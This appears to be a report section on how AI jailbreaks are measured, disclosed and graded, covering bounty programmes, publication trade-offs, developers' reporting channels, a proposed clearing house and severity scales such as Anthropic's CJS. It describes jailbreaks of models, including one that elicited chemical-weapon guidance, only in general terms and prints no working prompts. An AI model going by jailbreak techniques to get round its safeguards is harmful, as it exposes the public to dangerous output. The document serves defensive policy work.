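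A developer can also offer a reward for a successful attack. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that could get GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions. If someone collects such a reward, they probably spent less than $25,000 worth of effort on the jailbreak. An unclaimed reward shows only that the approved applicants found no such jailbreak in three months of testing, and some may hardly have tried.

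It would be more informative to report how the success rate grows with the attacker's effort, as Jain and colleagues do for rounds. OpenAI does something similar when it tests GPT-5.6's refusal training. It uses jailbreaks from its own red teaming that adapt over several messages, and plots how often the model resists in the worst case at each attacker budget. OpenAI warns that the results vary more at high budgets and calls them "directional rather than definitive". But readers most need a reliable figure at high budgets, which represent the most determined attackers.

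These all measure the cost of finding a jailbreak, but using one that somebody else has found may cost almost nothing. Once a universal jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find is posted on a forum, everyone who reads the post can use it for free until the developer notices and blocks it. A high cost of finding jailbreaks therefore protects the public only while the people who find them keep them private.

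## Who should be able to see the catalogue?

Keeping a jailbreak private also keeps it from people who could defend against it. Small developers can't test for attacks they have never heard of, and outsiders can't check a company's claim to have stopped one. Hardly anybody objects to publishing that role-play sometimes gets past refusal training, and few people would post a tested script that gets weapons advice out of a current model. People disagree about the material in between, such as attack code, detailed descriptions and scores for particular models.

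### The case for and against publishing

If researchers release their prompts and their judge, anyone can rerun the test, look for scoring mistakes and try the same attacks on a model the original study didn't test. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, requires this openness of anyone who submits an attack.

Maple and colleagues decided against publication for the MLCommons benchmark. Developers can train on public prompts or adjust a model until its answers pass a public judge, and either would raise the score without making the model safer. Publication may also help attackers, so Maple and colleagues suggest asking whether a release only documents a weakness or also reduces the effort, expertise or resources someone needs to exploit it.

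This test favours publishing taxonomies and withholding working prompts. But a taxonomy can still help attackers. FAR.AI built most of its toolkit from published mechanisms. A published prompt is dangerous immediately but may soon stop working, while a description of the mechanism takes more skill to use and stays useful for longer. Defenders can keep using it too, which is a good reason to publish it anyway.

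### How quickly can someone close the hole?

In ordinary computer security, the usual compromise is to tell the software's maker about a flaw privately, allow a few months for a fix and then publish the details. Whether this is better than publishing at once, or saying nothing, depends mostly on how long the fix takes.

Publishing an unfixed jailbreak makes sense mainly when private reporting doesn't work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a few people already know a jailbreak and misuse it twice a week. If nobody reports it, the developer takes a year to notice and fix it, which allows about 104 misuses. If a researcher publishes it, misuse rises to 100 times a week, but embarrassment pushes the developer to fix it within a week. Publication then does about as much harm as silence. If the fix takes a month, publication does about four times as much harm as silence. A private report that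 gets the jailbreak fixed in a week would allow only two misuses.

A developer that hosts its own model can change a classifier for every user at once, possibly overnight, but it is harder to tell when the repair is complete. A software patch can remove a particular bug, whereas a new classifier may block the reported jailbreak and still miss a variant. If the researcher who reported the jailbreak then publishes it, attackers can use it as a starting point for finding variants that still work.

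Once a model's weights are public, the developer can release a safer version but can't stop people from using the old one. In the example above, the extra misuse would continue for as long as people used the unpatched copies. Maple and colleagues consider disclosure especially risky for such models, and all eight systems in their benchmark have open weights.

Secrecy also protects an open-weight model less, because a skilled attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing, without a jailbreak. Keeping the prompt private mainly stops people who could paste it in but can't retrain a model. Secrecy may also protect closed models, since some attacks found on open-weight models transfer to them.

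### What researchers publish in practice

Iyer and colleagues released their taxonomy and data to everyone. Since the taxonomy draws on published papers, a determined attacker could have found most of the same techniques, though with much more searching.

FAR.AI is more selective. Its public report describes the kinds of building blocks in its toolkit and gives results for each model, but redacts details of the successful jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues gave the affected developers full transcripts, and sent frontier companies an unredacted report before publication so that the companies could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, other frontier developers and established security researchers can request the unredacted version, but must give their name, organisation and intended use. This seems sensible, although a capable researcher without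 a well-known employer may find it hard to qualify as "established".

MLCommons publishes its taxonomy, scoring rubric and judge's error rates, but withholds its prompts, templates and code, and doesn't say which attacks it used within each category. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the evidence under controlled conditions. Under this arrangement, one member organisation has reviewed the attack code. A review by an outsider with no stake in the benchmark would be more convincing.

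MLCommons also withholds each system's results for particular kinds of harm, such as weapons. This is partly because its judge makes too many mistakes and each category has only 24 seed prompts, so Maple and colleagues can't yet give proper margins of error. They also considered the worst harm each release could realistically cause, since nobody can take back published results. For weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average over all the systems. For child sexual exploitation, they plan to publish each system's results once these are accurate enough, because child-safety experts said this would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

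The security company Gray Swan has made a different choice with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but publishes scores for individual models. In its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of success against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers can use such scores to choose which model to try first, but they can also find a weak model with fairly little effort by trying several. Customers and regulators can use the scores to decide which developer to question. The case for publishing scores is therefore stronger than the case for publishing prompts.

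### Trying to report a jailbreak

Private reporting needs someone to receive the report, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that often nobody does. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS Research, an AI safety non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, and both stand to benefit from developers paying and crediting people who do this work.

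They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes, which reward people for finding flaws, for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit the jailbreak for grading against a rubric that outsiders can't see. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme.

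According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google's reason is that fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google prefers users to report them through its products. The two researchers reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

Their reply is only partly right. In the rapid-response experiments described earlier, a classifier trained on one example of each attack stopped most variants. But those experiments didn't test unfamiliar families of attack, and making a model robust in general may well take years. Some repairs will be slow, as Google argues, but that doesn't justify leaving researchers with nowhere suitable to send a report, because a developer can still watch for a jailbreak it can't yet block.

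Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement and can't track the report. Google has a separate form for illegal content, but doesn't guarantee that it will act on a submission. Both tools are designed to report a single answer, so they are poorly suited to describing a jailbreak that works on hundreds of requests.

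SpaceXAI tells people to report problems with its models by e-mail. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply and had no way to find out whether the company had ignored his report.

Companies may also have a legal reason to keep their records private. In 2024, legal scholars warned that a written record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs show that the developer was negligent. Researchers face legal uncertainty too, because trying to obtain harmful answers breaks most developers' usage rules, and promises not to sue people who report security flaws may not cover jailbreaks.

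### Confidentiality and self-graded severity

The bounty agreements still apply after the developer fixes the problem. Anthropic's programme bars participants from discussing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's requires confidentiality for all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant may tell a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. If the agreement forbids this, keeping the first company's secrets could leave the second company's users exposed.

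They would let developers keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They also want exceptions to confidentiality for telling governments and other affected developers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's other main complaint is that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks in their own products. A company that advertises how well its safeguards withstood outside testing has an incentive to call a successful attack minor. They propose public rubrics and an appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the overrides would appear in published statistics.

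Anthropic has a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, run through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. Submissions are unpaid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic opened this programme because of government pressure, and that the severity of the risk doesn't explain why its weapons programme remains closed.

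Pressure probably did matter, but there is also a good reason to treat the subjects differently. If a jailbreak reveals a software flaw, the software's maker can usually fix it, which makes the leaked information much less useful, but no such fix exists for a chemical weapon. This difference justifies keeping harmful answers secret for longer, though not a permanent ban on saying that a jailbreak existed.

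### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent organisation to handle reports. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which since 1988 has received reports of software flaws, worked with the affected companies on fixes and then published advisories. A company can't suppress a report, because the centre also has a copy.

A clearing house for jailbreaks would accept reports all year and check who was submitting them. It would grade each jailbreak against a common rubric, with specialists judging whether the answers it elicited were dangerous. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited period of secrecy. Afterwards, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and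 how long they took to fix.

A clearing house would solve the problem of jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, which no company's own programme handles well. But it would hold unfixed jailbreaks for many leading models, perhaps along with the answers they produced. Thieves or foreign intelligence services would want these, so the clearing house would need much better security than a typical research non-profit has. Its staff would also have to decide when a jailbreak counts as fixed, which is difficult if close variants still work.

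In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. It gives researchers one place to submit reports, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the project is at an early stage and depends on AI developers taking part.

Developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability. A company that finds a new attack can therefore warn its competitors without warning the public. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* distinguishes this from incident reporting, in which companies usually inform a regulator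 after something has gone wrong.

The arrangement is voluntary and leaves out some important developers. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six member firms in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test, wasn't among them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public figures on how much the members use the channel. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how many warnings it carries.

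### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, after Amazon researchers reported getting it to produce an exploit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe this as an alleged jailbreak with a narrow scope. The security newsletter issue *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from Resilient Cyber, refers to an "export ban".

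Anthropic retrained its classifier, and the model was available worldwide again by 3 July, when *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported its return.

If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could produce the same exploit, suspending the model did more to inconvenience its users than to stop criminals. But a government that hears of a jailbreak days after a launch can't easily check such a claim. There was also no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. In response, Anthropic worked with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a draft severity scale, which it hopes will let developers and governments discuss these risks in consistent terms.

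### Anthropic's severity scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to find its level.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could do the same with tools they already have | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
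| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many tasks or targets |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes skill with language models and a lot of effort | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public or very easy to find |

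If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would be. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to block it. Mitchell gives two of Anthropic's examples: a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while getting a model to produce an SQL injection found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

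Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, to show how the capability gain can change. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw in December 2021, when it became public and no other tool could find it, the gain would have been high. If someone jailbreaks a model into doing the same thing today, the gain is zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker learns nothing new.

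This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first. It also means a developer's score can improve because other companies' safeguards are poor. If three capable models all write the same exploit after a simple jailbreak, each developer can argue that its model adds nothing beyond the other two. All three could then score zero, even though attackers would lose something if all three developers fixed the problem. The draft is unclear about whether a competitor's jailbroken model counts as a tool that attackers already have.

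The scale would have made the argument over Fable 5 more specific, though it would not have settled it alone. On Anthropic's account, the reported exploit provided no capability gain, so it would have scored CJS-0. Someone who believed the jailbreak could also uncover flaws that no other model could find would have scored it much higher. Independent testers could have investigated this disagreement by giving other models the same task.

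A jailbreak's score also depends on who knows about it. A technique that took months to find may get zero for discoverability while the researcher keeps it confidential, and full marks after it appears on a forum. The difference correctly reflects the danger, but a developer with strict confidentiality agreements will tend to report lower scores than one whose researchers publish. Developers should therefore date any score they publish and state whether the technique was public at the time.

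0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a different measure, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models. It gives a score out of 10 for how widely and how well a jailbreak works:

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.30*S* + 0.30*F*)

Here *V* is the share of tested vendors affected, *M* the share of models, *S* the share of subjects the technique can be adapted to, and *F* the average quality of the answers. A jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average answer quality of 80%, scores 6.95. The formula doesn't account for what attackers could already do, so a jailbreak that reliably produces textbook material could score highly. A clearing house could use the number of affected vendors to decide whom to notify, and how much the jailbreak adds to attackers' capabilities to decide how urgently.

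### The Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own framework for cyber jailbreaks. In *Explained*, Kumari lists the framework's four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. These closely resemble Anthropic's axes. The scores rank jailbreaks by risk so that developers know which to fix first. The Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until 21 December.

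Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens the framework to CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to grade software flaws. A common scale should make it harder for one company to call a jailbreak minor when another would treat it as an emergency. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a standard that no single vendor controls and an independent check on the grading, which the framework only partly provides. The Forum isn't a single vendor, but its members are the companies whose products it would help to grade. The framework also doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, where the bounty programmes have their strictest confidentiality terms and researchers still can't see the rubric.
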